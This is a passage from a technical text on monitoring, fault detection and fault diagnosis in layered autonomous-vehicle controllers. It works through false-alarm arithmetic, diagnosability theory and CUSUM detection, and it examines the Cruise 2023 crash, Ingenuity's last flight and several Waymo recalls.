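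$$10^{-4} \times 10^{-3} = 10^{-7} \text{ per hour}$$

Now suppose that 5% of the planner's mistakes have a cause that also defeats the monitor, such as a camera that doesn't show a pedestrian in dark clothing. These alone contribute

$$10^{-4} \times 0.05 = 5 \times 10^{-6} \text{ per hour}$$

This rate is 50 times higher, so a fleet that drives 10,000 hours a day would have an undetected mistake about every 20 days instead of every 1,000. Making the monitor ten times better at catching the 95% of mistakes without a shared cause would hardly help, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the shared cause. This is why the car industry's rules allow a safety requirement to be split between two components only if the components are independent.

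Two programs can share a cause of failure even if different teams write them. They may use the same cameras, map, clock or power supply, or learn from the same mislabelled images. They may also implement the same wrong requirement. If the specification says that pedestrians cross only at crossings, a planner and a monitor that both follow it will make the same mistake when someone crosses elsewhere. A system diagram can hide these shared causes because it shows the programs as separate modules, even when they effectively provide only one safeguard.

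Testers can look for shared causes by disturbing the shared inputs. They can blank a camera, shift the position estimate by two metres or load last month's map, and count how often the planner and the monitor fail together. Measuring the monitor's miss rate on the road is much harder. As with the rover's subtasks, confirming a rate of one failure in a thousand takes about 3,000 trials without a miss, and each trial requires a planner mistake. At one mistake per 10,000 hours, that takes 30 million hours of driving. Simulated faults make the test feasible, but the result then depends on how closely they resemble real ones.

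Using a different sensor for the monitor, such as radar, removes some shared causes of failure. It can also make the monitor and the planner disagree more often, and each disagreement may stop the vehicle unnecessarily.

### Needless interventions, and stops that aren't safe

An unnecessary override can itself cause an accident. The developers of Auto GCAS therefore ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. Hobbs and colleagues report that one pilot said a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off, leaving them with no protection. To determine when the system should intervene, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive at the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. From the results, they derived a threshold of 1.5 seconds before the last possible recovery. Interventions later than that don't count as a nuisance, because an alert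 pilot would already have acted.

Even a very low rate of false alarms can make a car brake unnecessarily often. A monitor that checks ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If one check in 100,000 gives a false alarm, the car brakes hard unnecessarily about once every three hours, perhaps with a lorry close behind. Requiring three alarms in a row before braking would remove many of these false alarms, but it adds a delay of 0.2 seconds. At 30 m/s, the car then needs 96 metres to stop instead of 90, and with 80 metres of reliable sensing its maximum speed drops from 28 to 27 m/s.

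Sometimes the fallback itself isn't safe. For example, a solar-powered rover that stops in shadow to wait for instructions may run out of energy.

A drone's monitor needs a battery limit, similar to a stopping distance, that leaves enough power to reach a safe landing site. Suppose the nearest site is 1,200 metres away and the drone flies at 10 m/s through the air. In still air it needs 120 seconds to get there, plus perhaps 30 to descend. Against a headwind of 4 m/s, the flight takes 200 seconds, so the drone must turn back with at least 230 seconds of power left. A monitor that assumed still air would switch to the fallback too late for the drone to reach the site. A drone that loses its position estimate can't follow this plan and may have to descend wherever it is.

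Stopping a car on a railway crossing or in a motorway tunnel may be more dangerous than driving on. Moving off the road also has risks. In 2023, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian while pulling over. A fallback that leaves the tunnel or finds a free stretch of hard shoulder has to detect lanes, predict other cars and choose a path, which makes it a second driving system with much the same perception and verification problems as the first. Braking in a straight line is far easier to verify, and engineers can rely on it in operating domains where stopping in the lane is acceptable.

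## Detecting a fault and finding which level caused it

A fallback helps only if it doesn't depend on the part that has failed. Braking in a straight line protects a car whose planner has made a mistake, but not one whose brakes have worn out. The vehicle must therefore identify roughly what went wrong, often within a second. Its engineers need a much more exact diagnosis afterwards, or they may repair the wrong level.

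### Four tasks with different deadlines

Detection means noticing that something is wrong, and isolation means finding the component responsible. Containment keeps the fault from disturbing other components. Recovery brings the vehicle to a safe state.

Suppose a fault in the tracking level makes a car drift sideways at 0.5 m/s, with 0.6 metres left before it enters the next lane. A fallback that pushes back at 1 m/s² needs half a second to stop the drift, and the car moves another 0.125 metres in that time. The fallback must therefore take over within 0.95 seconds. Designers might divide the time like this:

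| Task | What it must deliver | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Containment | The other programs keep running | In place before the fault |
| Detection | An alarm | 0.6 s after the drift begins |
| Isolation on board | Enough information to choose a fallback that avoids the faulty part | 0.3 s after the alarm |
| Recovery | The car stops drifting, then stops safely | Starts by 0.95 s |
| Isolation afterwards | The exact component and cause | Before the repaired software goes out |

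A rover standing on level ground can wait days for most of this. A small helicopter may have a tenth of a second.

### Residuals and fault signatures

Many monitors compare what the vehicle does with what a model predicts. The difference is called a residual:

$$r = y_{\text{measured}} - y_{\text{predicted}}$$

If the tracking level commands braking at 3 m/s² and the car slows at only 2.2 m/s², the residual is −0.8 m/s². A monitor might raise an alarm whenever the residual exceeds 0.5 m/s² in either direction. But a 6% downhill slope alone reduces the deceleration by about 0.6 m/s², so a model that ignores slopes would cause false alarms on steep streets. Raising the threshold to 1 m/s² would stop these alarms, but the monitor would miss brakes that had lost a quarter of their force.

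One residual rarely identifies the cause, so engineers make a signature table, which lists the monitors that each fault triggers. The table below uses three monitors. The first compares the camera with the lidar, the second checks whether the car can physically follow the planned path, and the third measures how far the car is from that path.

| Fault | Sensors disagree | Plan infeasible | Tracking error |
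|---|---|---|---|
| Camera misplaces a van | Alarm | – | – |
| Camera and lidar both miss a pedestrian | – | – | – |
| Planner asks for too sharp a curve | – | Alarm | Alarm |
| Planner ignores a pedestrian that perception reported | – | – | – |
| Tracker steers too little | – | – | Alarm |
| Tyres lose grip | – | – | Alarm |

Weak steering and lost grip have the same signature. A fourth monitor can distinguish them by giving a simple reference tracker the same path and position as the controller's own tracker, then comparing their steering commands. If the commands match, the controller's tracker is probably fine and the problem is at a lower level.

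The two pedestrian faults also look alike, and both look like normal driving. A monitor that checks the path against the list of detected objects would catch a planner that ignored a detected pedestrian. It can't catch the other fault, because a pedestrian both sensors missed isn't on the list. Detecting that fault requires a sensor that fails in different conditions, such as a thermal camera.

The tracking monitor has a similar weakness, because it relies on the car's estimate of its own position. If that estimate is half a metre off, the tracker will hold the car half a metre from the path while the measured error stays near zero.

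Engineers can check such a table by injecting faults and recording which alarms follow. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) provides 94 fault-injection routines for camera, lidar and radar data. It recommends comparing sensors with one another to find calibration faults, and checking timestamps and frame order to find software faults. A monitor that raises an alarm only after ten bad frames in a row will miss an intermittent fault that never lasts that long.

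### How many faults the modules can identify

When two modules disagree, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Spivak and Carlone, 2020) adapts a 1960s theory about computers that test one another. A system is $t$-diagnosable if the test results always identify every faulty module when at most $t$ are faulty. The theory assumes that a healthy module always tests others correctly, while a faulty one may report any result.

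In a ring of five modules, each module tests the next. If only module 1 is faulty, module 5 reports it, and module 1 may pass module 2. If modules 1 and 2 are both faulty, module 5 still reports module 1, module 1 may pass module 2, and module 2 may pass module 3. The two cases can give the same results, so this ring can identify one fault but not two.

In general, three conditions must hold:

- There are at least $2t+1$ modules, so healthy ones outnumber faulty ones.
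- At least $t$ other modules test each module.
- For every $p$ from 0 to $t-1$, any group of $n-2t+p$ of the $n$ modules tests more than $p$ modules outside the group.

The worked example is a system of 11 modules that locates a car using satellite navigation, lidar, cameras, motion sensors and a map. It meets the first two conditions for identifying two faults but fails the third, because one group of eight modules tests only one module outside the group and the condition requires at least two. The system is therefore guaranteed to identify only a single fault.

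Comparing results over time can identify more faults. Three of the modules update 100 times a second, and on their own they can identify one fault. Over three successive updates, with tests that link one update to the next, they can identify three. However, the theory counts a module separately at each update, so a module that stays broken for all three counts as three faults, the maximum. The gain is therefore mostly for brief faults.

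*Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) dropped the assumption that healthy modules always produce correct test results. The researchers applied their monitors to Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, in ten kinds of simulated scene, including a pedestrian hidden by a truck and an overturned truck. Eighteen tests compared the obstacles reported by the camera, lidar, radar and the module that merges their data. A probabilistic model inferred which outputs and modules were faulty, usually in under five milliseconds.

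The model classified 96.7% of outputs correctly but only 83.0% of modules. With four modules, that is about two misclassified modules in every three snapshots. A crude rule of always blaming the less reliable sensor did slightly better on modules, at 85.6%, though it tends to report too many faults. Adding a second time step raised the model's module accuracy only to 83.7%.

During driving, the main task is to identify which output is unreliable. The difference between outputs and modules matters more afterwards, when an engineer needs to know which module to fix. The tests can also miss faults. One compares only the number of obstacles, so if the lidar misses a pedestrian and the camera reports one that doesn't exist, the test still passes because the numbers match.

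### Why learned levels are harder to diagnose

When ordinary software fails, it often crashes, returns an error code or misses a deadline. But a neural network that misreads an image still returns an answer in the usual format at the usual time. The computer has executed every instruction correctly, so it has no error to report.

The network's confidence is a poor substitute for an error message. A typical classifier gives each category a score $s_i$ and converts the scores into confidences that add up to 100%:

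$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Suppose a network can classify objects only as vehicles or road signs, and it gives an overturned lorry a score of 1 for "vehicle" and 6 for "sign". The softmax formula converts these scores into 99.3% confidence in "sign". The confidence is high because softmax only compares the known categories with one another, and there is no category for objects unlike anything in training.

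Faults are also harder to find in a multi-level controller because a good lower level can hide an upper level's mistakes. Suppose a car at 25 m/s comes up behind a lorry at 15 m/s. If the manoeuvre level reacts when the lorry is 50 metres ahead, the car has to brake at 1 m/s². After retraining, the manoeuvre level doesn't react until the lorry is 12 metres ahead, and the levels below brake at 4.2 m/s² instead. The car can brake at up to 6 m/s² on a dry road, so there is no collision and every test passes. On a wet road it can brake at only 3 m/s², and it hits the lorry. Investigators who look only at the crash may blame the rain or the brakes instead of the manoeuvre level.

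The fault was visible months earlier in the recorded braking, which had quadrupled. Developers should therefore track how much margin each level uses, as well as whether the vehicle crashes.

### Recognising unfamiliar input

An out-of-distribution detector is meant to flag input that differs from the training data. Developers often set its threshold so that it catches 95% of a collection of unfamiliar images, then measure how many ordinary images it flags. At ten images a second, a detector that flags 5% of ordinary images raises about 1,800 false alarms an hour. If one image in 10,000 is really unfamiliar, only about one alarm in 500 is genuine. The 95% detection rate applies only to the kinds of unfamiliar image that the developers collected, and may not hold for others.

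Accumulating evidence over time reduces false alarms. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) applies this approach to networks that forecast where other road users will go. These forecasts are easy to check because the car soon observes what happened. The detector monitors the forecast errors for a change in distribution. It also allows for two normal patterns of error, so difficult but familiar traffic need not trigger an alarm.

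The standard way to find such a change is a running sum, called CUSUM:

$$S_t = \max\left(0,\; S_{t-1} + \ln\frac{g(e_t)}{f(e_t)}\right)$$

Here $e_t$ is the latest error, $f$ is the normal distribution of errors and $g$ is the one expected in unfamiliar scenes. Each error that fits $g$ better than $f$ raises the sum, and the alarm sounds when the sum passes a threshold. For an average of $\gamma$ samples between false alarms, the delay is roughly

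$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{\ln\gamma}{D}, \qquad D = \frac{(\Delta\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

where $\Delta\mu$ is the rise in the average error and $\sigma$ is its usual spread. The formula for $D$ holds for errors with a bell-shaped distribution.

Suppose the average error rises by 0.3 metres, the spread is also 0.3 metres, and the car checks ten times a second. If it allows one false alarm an hour, it detects the rise after about 2.1 seconds. If it allows one in 1,000 hours, detection takes 3.5 seconds, in which a car at 15 m/s travels 52 metres. Cutting false alarms by a factor of 1,000 adds only 1.4 seconds to the delay, but even the shorter delay is too long if a pedestrian steps off the kerb. If the error rises by 0.6 metres, the delay at the stricter setting is only 0.9 seconds.

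*Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) describes the same trade-off, and grades driving data sets as easy, moderate or hard partly by how much the errors scatter. The simple formula also treats successive errors as independent, but in traffic one bad forecast usually follows another, so false alarms would be more frequent than the formula predicts. Detectors of this kind suit gradual changes, such as fog or an unfamiliar city, better than sudden dangers.

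### Keeping a fault from spreading

Engineers contain faults by limiting what programs share. Separate processors let one level keep running when another level's processor fails. Memory partitions stop one program from overwriting another's data. Time partitions give each program a fixed share of the processor, such as two milliseconds in every ten for the tracker, so a planner stuck in a loop can't delay the steering.

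NASA's Mars helicopter Ingenuity shows how this works. According to Grip, Lam and colleagues, in *Flight Control System for NASA's Mars Helicopter*, it had a fast mobile-phone processor for analysing camera images and a simpler, more dependable flight computer for keeping the aircraft stable. The phone processor ran ordinary Linux, which doesn't guarantee that a result arrives on time. The design dealt with failures in three ways:

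- If the navigation estimate arrived late, the flight computer updated the last one from the motion sensors.
- If 50 estimates in a row failed to arrive, which took a tenth of a second, it switched to a simpler estimator and landed.
- The flight computer ran every instruction on two cores. If they disagreed, a separate chip handed control to a spare computer, which also began a landing.

These measures protect against a crashed program or a radiation hit, but not against a plausible wrong answer. A bad plan can arrive on time, in the right format and through the intended interface, so partitions let it through. Only a check of the plan's content, such as the Perseverance rover's clearance check, can stop it. Partitions also do little for levels that share one network, as in LiteVLA-H, because those levels have no boundary between them.

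### Replaying a failure with one part swapped

The most direct way to test what caused a failure is to rerun the same situation with one component replaced. If a car hits a cone with the new planner and avoids it with the old one, the change of planner contributed to the crash.

Preventing the failure by replacing the planner doesn't prove that the planner was at fault, because a more cautious planner might also have avoided a cone that perception had put in the wrong place. Investigators should therefore also test the suspect component in a system that works. They should try replacing other components in the failed system too, since several different changes may each prevent the failure.

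Replaying a recording works only until the new planner steers differently, because the car would then no longer be where the recorded images show it. After that, investigators need a simulator to generate what the car would have seen, and the simulator's errors affect the evidence.

In *Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) built a set of 72 test cases in Apollo. For each one, they replaced one function with an older or deliberately faulty version, and kept the case only if the original system passed and the altered one failed. They ran each case at least three times because the same software can behave differently from run to run.

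A tool called HINT looks for the fault without rerunning the simulation. It uses language models to analyze the recording, propose a faulty module and check whether that module's output made sense given its inputs. In one real bug, a car refused to overtake a nearly stationary vehicle because of a wrong condition in the prediction module, which has over 29,000 lines of code. The module forecast that the other vehicle would get in the way. The planner seemed to be at fault, but its response to that forecast was sensible.

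HINT identified the right module for eight of nine real bugs. When it was wrong, it mostly confused neighbouring modules, where cause and effect are hardest to separate. For seven of the nine bugs, its top five candidates also included the right class (a named block of code). This improves on the tools that *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) reviewed six months earlier, which could find a faulty module or setting but not the faulty lines.

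Nine bugs is a small sample, the test cases contain no perception faults, and every failure appeared within five seconds of its cause. HINT finds faulty code by comparing it with the design documents. This wouldn't work for a trained network, because no document describes what its weights should do. A swap test still works on a network, but it can only show that one version fails where another succeeds.

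To make a swap test possible, the vehicle has to record:

- the raw sensor data, with the time of each measurement;
- every message between levels, including the active option;
- the internal memory of any network that has one;
- the exact versions of the weights, settings and map, and any random seeds;
- every alarm and override, and what the actuators really did.

The messages take up little space, but one camera that takes 30 colour images a second at 1,000 by 600 pixels produces about 190 gigabytes an hour. Compression reduces this, but it alters the pixels, and a network may respond differently to the altered image. A practical compromise is to overwrite old data continuously and save the last minute or so whenever a monitor raises an alarm, although a fault that sets off no alarm may then leave no record.

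### Cruise, October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) uses the reports of an investigation that Cruise commissioned to reconstruct what happened next. Times are in seconds from the robotaxi's impact.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The other car hits the pedestrian |
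| −2.0 | The robotaxi loses track of her, apart from brief detections |
| −0.78 | She enters its lane; braking now would have avoided her |
| −0.25 | It commands braking and steering |
| 0 | It hits her at 30 km/h and classifies the collision as a side impact |
| 1.78 | It stops, with her underneath |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over |
| 5.8 | A wheel-slip monitor orders it to stop |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest, having dragged her about 6 metres |

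The engineering firm Exponent examined the technical causes and identified no hardware or software failure. According to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), Exponent found that the car had accurately detected and tracked the pedestrian. Koopman's timeline shows that the car did so earlier on but lost track of her at the critical moment.

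The dragging is hard to attribute to one level. The collision detector misclassified the impact. The manoeuvre level then did what its designers intended after a side impact, and the levels below carried out its command. The car also failed to recognise that it was already in the lane next to the kerb, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. A correct classification would probably have prevented the dragging, as would a rule against moving after a collision until a person had looked at the video. A correct position estimate might also have prevented it. Swap tests could therefore implicate three components, and repairing only the collision detector would leave faults in the other two.

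The rule for moving after a collision is the easiest to fix. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car had waited only a twentieth of a second before moving. Koopman recommends that the car wait briefly for remote staff after any collision.

The wheel-slip monitor had no information about a person. It ended the dragging because it detected a residual, in this case that the wheels weren't moving the car as they should. Without it, the car might have continued for up to 30 metres. But it acted four seconds after the car had started to move, and the car took three more seconds to stop. A better residual was available before the car moved. The car had tracked a person close by, lost her and then registered an impact. Software that treated her disappearance as an alarm could have kept the car where it was.

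The car's data let investigators time events to hundredths of a second, but the records of what people did afterwards were worse. The law firm Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 people and reviewed over 205,000 documents for the report that Cruise (2024) filed with a Californian regulator, but the firm couldn't establish for certain which video of the crash the company had shown to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles. Koopman adds that the published reports mention no methodical procedure for preserving evidence such as the vehicle's configuration.

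### Ingenuity's last flight, January 2024

Ingenuity's engineers wrote its controller's rules by hand, including those for tracking features on the ground, combining sensor readings and switching between phases of flight. Its last flight is still relevant to learned controllers, because a network can also produce a plausible but wrong estimate.

The navigation system estimated sideways speed by tracking visible features on the ground, which it assumed to be roughly flat. By early 2024 the helicopter had reached steep, smooth sand ripples with few features to track. SpaceNews reports that navigation problems began on Flight 70. On Flight 71 they triggered an emergency landing, and the helicopter touched down while moving sideways at about 2.5 m/s, five times its design limit.

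On that flight, the vehicle detected the problem and the fallback took over, but the landing was still far too fast. This was probably because, in the design Grip and colleagues describe, only the camera could correct the estimate of sideways speed. The backup estimator used the motion sensors and a laser that measured height, so it couldn't remove an error already in that estimate. Identifying the camera as the cause wouldn't have helped without another sensor to replace it.

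Flight 72, on 18 January, was a short vertical hop to 12 metres. According to JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024), the navigation system ran out of features to track about 20 seconds after take-off. By 32 seconds into the flight, the helicopter was on the ground and had stopped transmitting. Photographs that arrived six days later showed severe damage to its rotor blades.

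The investigators had no "black boxes or eyewitnesses", as Håvard Grip, the helicopter's first pilot, put it, so they worked from photographs and the data sent during the flight. Disturbed sand showed that the helicopter had bounced and slid, as on Flight 71. All four blades had snapped about a third of the way from the tip, which suggested that similar loads had broken them. This overturned the first theory, that the blades had hit the ground. The most likely explanation is that the helicopter landed fast and sideways on a slope and tipped so abruptly that its spinning blades broke.

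The flight data recorded the navigation failure, but the order of events around touchdown is less certain. Grip told SpaceNews that fatigue or unseen damage from Flight 71 might have broken the blades just before landing. Ingenuity's computers and sensors survived the crash, so a recorder that preserved the last few seconds through the loss of power might have established the order. The investigators recommended navigation that copes with featureless ground and more robust handling of flight data when something goes wrong.

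## Where modules help and where they fail

Investigators can find a fault by swapping one level of a controller only if the levels are separable, and developers of self-driving cars disagree about how separable they should be. In a modular controller, each part has its own task and sends the next part signals that engineers have defined. An end-to-end controller is one network, trained as a whole, that turns sensor data into steering and braking. Many real designs, including Waymo's, fall between the two. Waymo's recalls since 2025 provide an unusually detailed public record of what can go wrong where two parts meet.

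### The case for each design

Modules make proofs smaller, since verifiers can handle a small tracking network but not one that processes the whole street scene. Their interfaces are also readable, so an engineer can see from a log that the planner output too sharp a curve. Engineers can also replace one part at a time, as Neary and colleagues did when a single policy failed on their ground vehicle. In *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue that modules also help performance, because a two-level robot can reserve a large vision-language model for reasoning about objects and space while a smaller network handles continuous movement.

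One argument for joint training is that a hand-made interface between modules discards useful information. Suppose the perception module describes every pedestrian by position, speed and size. The planner may then receive identical descriptions of a teenager looking at a phone and a police officer holding up a hand. Engineers can add fields for gaze and gestures, but they have to think of each one in advance. A network trained as a whole can pass on whatever information proved useful in training.

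Separately trained modules also have separate objectives. Training a detector to reduce its average position error penalises a 30-centimetre error equally at any distance. That error hardly matters at 60 metres, but beside a parked van it uses up half of a 0.6-metre clearance. In joint training, the errors that lead to bad driving cause the largest corrections, so the detector improves where accuracy matters for planning. Tesla and the British company Wayve are the best-known developers of end-to-end driving.

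Joint training doesn't remove conflicts between objectives, though. Someone still has to decide how to weigh delays against near misses, either in the reward or by choosing which human driving to imitate. A reviewer may find that decision easier to read and dispute in a modular controller, where it can be a line of code, than in a single network, where it is spread across the weights.

Waymo rejects both highly modular and purely end-to-end designs. It started with specialised modules for tasks such as detecting pedestrians, tracking cars and telling when a light changes, but now calls that approach "modular spaghetti" that can't be maintained at scale. It prefers a few large models that learn from data what is relevant, instead of relying on "brittle human priors". It also warns that pure end-to-end networks risk "black box failures" because how they reach a decision is hard to understand,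 so it adds the separate layer that checks each trajectory.

Waymo's first objection is about the cost of maintaining software, and its second is about assurance. A company that merges modules to reduce maintenance also removes interfaces where an assessor could have run checks, so the safety argument depends more on the interfaces that remain.

### The school-bus recall

In the United States, drivers generally must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove on while the lights were still flashing. Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety.

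This behaviour involved two functions, one that predicts what other road users intend to do and one that keeps the car from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. The second function had been in the cars for some time without causing the behaviour. Then a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the first function made its predictions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved the car out of the way.

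In one incident that NHTSA investigated, a self-driving car with no safety operator on board stopped, then steered around the front of a school bus and drove down its left side. It passed the bus's extended crossing arm, close to students who were getting off, and then the stop arm.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Date of the release with the new prediction method |
| Mid-September | Waymo deploys it broadly |
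| 22 September | First known event: a car slows to 5 mph, then passes the bus |
| 25 September | First of 12 police citations |
| October | Engineers look into a rise in such events and find the cause |
| 30 October | A safety committee orders a fix outside the normal release schedule |
| 5–17 November | All affected cars receive the fix |
| 14 November | Last of the 12 citations |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
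| 10 December | Waymo files the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a query into whether the fix worked |

Waymo reported no collisions. After the fix, getting out of another vehicle's way no longer took priority over staying stopped for a school bus. The fix also improved behaviour around school buses in other ways.

The filing shows that an unchanged function began to misbehave because its input had changed, but not that the new predictions were wrong. A prediction that the bus driver wants to pull away soon may be accurate, in which case the mistake would be acting on it. Waymo also doesn't specify which parts were learned and which were hand-written. Regardless, a test of the predictor alone could have passed, and a test of the older function with recorded predictions from the old release would have passed.

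Modules helped with the diagnosis. Because prediction and priority were separate functions, Waymo's engineers could identify the interaction between them within six weeks of the first known event. With a single network, they might have known only that the new version passed buses more often than the previous one.

Waymo doesn't seem to have found every cause of its school bus violations. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, listed at least five violations after Waymo had assured it that a fix was in place. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that, a year later, NHTSA found that most of the incidents had occurred after November 2025, when Waymo said the fix was complete. NHTSA's new query is meant to determine whether the fix was adequate and what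 caused the later incidents.

Waymo's software fix may have lowered the rate of school bus incidents even if most of them came after it, because the period after the fix was much longer. Suppose there were 20 incidents in the nine weeks from mid-September to mid-November, and the weekly rate then fell by three quarters. Over the next 40 school weeks, there would still be 22 incidents, a majority of the total. The real numbers aren't public. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that the total count is hidden and that Waymo says it has had no citations since March. The lack of citations is weak evidence of safety, because a citation requires a witness or a camera, and the first known event in 2025 didn't lead to a citation.

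The incidents may have become rarer, but they did not stop. Either the same interaction still occurred in some situations, or cars also passed buses for other reasons, such as failing to recognise the flashing lights. The recall filing describes one way a car can pass a school bus illegally, and the fix does not protect against others.

### Floods, work zones and closed lanes

Waymo also recalled 1,212 vehicles in May 2025 because their software could let them hit roadway barriers, according to NHTSA's *Software May Cause Vehicle to Hit Roadway Barrier*. A recall in May 2026 is easier to assign to a level. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo described an empty robotaxi that came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit on 20 April. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and drove in. Perception had worked, so the fault lay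 in the response, though Waymo didn't explain why the car slowed instead of stopping. Until it had a permanent fix, Waymo kept its cars off faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was high.

The freeway cases are harder to interpret. Fox News reports that Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. By June 2026 it was recalling 3,871 vehicles because they could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 events. In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned work zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking off a closed lane.

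Waymo told NHTSA that the cars gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. These faults are in different levels of the controller. If a car recognises the cones but swerves between them to avoid a slow lorry, engineers have to change how the manoeuvre level ranks hazards, but that change will not help a car that never recognises the closure. Waymo reported that the cars in the Phoenix events failed to recognise the signs, and it left both explanations open for the Bay Area events.

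The remedy addressed both. New software improved the recognition of work zones, gave them a more appropriate priority and slowed the car when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also improved the way it identifies planned closures and gave remote staff more ability to help. Slowing down helps only if the car has detected the work zone. A list of planned closures can keep the car out even if its cameras miss every sign, but it omits closures that a road crew sets up in an emergency.

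Waymo returned to freeways on 25 June 2026. Its cars had eight more incidents involving closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). On 5 November, three cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 (Associated Press, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). The next day, another car tried to overtake police on Interstate 280 and briefly drove onto the shoulder. The police were carrying out a traffic break, in which a patrol car with its lights on weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*).

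California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" and repeated entries into work zones "despite corrective actions" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then suspended freeway driving in all its markets (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The ban lasts until Waymo corrects the problems (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*).

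On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, each of which appears to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerns closed freeway lanes and has no permanent remedy yet, and the other concerns intersections where a person directs traffic. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes the collision behind the second recall. A car followed an officer's directions, but then something temporarily blocked the officer from view. Waymo had already finished updating the software for this recall on 6 November.

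That collision may have happened because the instruction to wait lapsed when the officer disappeared from view. That would be the same kind of unsafe command as releasing the brakes when a pedestrian vanishes from one camera frame. This is an inference, and the car could also have misread the situation in other ways. In August, Waymo had given an officer's hand signals as an example of what its vision-language model helps the car understand. The car followed the signals at first, so the collision doesn't show that the model misread them.

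| Recall | What Waymo reported | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| School buses, December 2025 | New predictions triggered an older function | Why incidents continued after the fix |
| Flooded roads, May 2026 | The car detected the water but only slowed | Why it did not stop |
| Freeway work zones, June 2026 | Wrong priority, failed recognition, or both | Which cause applied in the Bay Area |
| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | Cars entered closed lanes and kept driving | Whether the June remedy failed or a new cause appeared |
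| Manual traffic control, November 2026 | Something blocked the car's view of an officer | Why the car then moved |

Closed-lane incidents returned within months, which suggests that the June remedy was incomplete. It's unclear whether the gap was in recognition, in priorities or in the list of planned closures. In three of the five cases, though, Waymo's own account says the car detected or obeyed the right thing but then acted wrongly, so better perception alone would not have prevented those incidents.

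### How levels fall out of step

Retraining one level changes the inputs of the next, and the school-bus recall is one example of the problems this can cause. Suppose a function moves the car aside when the predicted probability that a bus is about to pull out exceeds 0.7. The old predictor gave waiting school buses probabilities between 0.4 and 0.6. The new one is more accurate on average across all traffic, but it gives them between 0.5 and 0.8, so the car now sometimes moves aside and drives past children.

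A simple bound shows how little comfort a small change offers. Run both versions on the same recorded scenes, and let $\delta$ be the fraction of scenes in which their outputs differ. The next level can behave differently only in those scenes, so its failure rate $q$ satisfies

$$|q_{\text{new}} - q_{\text{old}}| \le \delta$$

If the outputs differ in only 0.1% of scenes, the failure rate could still rise by one failure per thousand scenes, which would be disastrous for a car. The bound is still useful for choosing which scenes to retest. Out of ten million recorded scenes, engineers need to rerun the rest of the controller only on the 10,000 where the outputs differ. As in any replay, they need a simulator from the point where the car's motion departs from the recording.

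When both levels learn, the upper level can also adapt to the lower level's defects. Suppose a half-trained steering policy moves the car only 60% as far sideways as the manoeuvre level requests. The manoeuvre level learns to request 1.67 metres when the car needs to move 1 metre, because that earns the highest reward, and the two levels drive well together. If developers then install an accurate steering policy, the car moves the full 1.67 metres and may end up in the next lane, even though the new policy meets its own specification.

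The same effect makes joint training unstable, because each level learns while the other is changing. The manoeuvre level learns from stored experience, in which a request for 1.67 metres moved the car 1 metre. As the steering policy improves, the same request comes to move the car 1.5 metres. The stored examples are then misleading, so the manoeuvre level overshoots until it relearns the relationship. As the manoeuvre level starts to request smaller movements, the steering policy gets less practice with large ones and may get worse at them.

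Developers can avoid this by training the lower level first and freezing it, but this limits what the system can learn. They can also update the upper level more slowly, or correct the stored examples. Hindsight experience replay, an older method that Xie and colleagues mention, replaces the goal in a stored run with the one the robot actually reached. If the robot was told to move 1.67 metres and moved 1 metre, the run becomes an example of how to move 1 metre. This makes training more stable, but an assessor still has to check whether a 1-metre command in the finished system moves the vehicle 1 metre.

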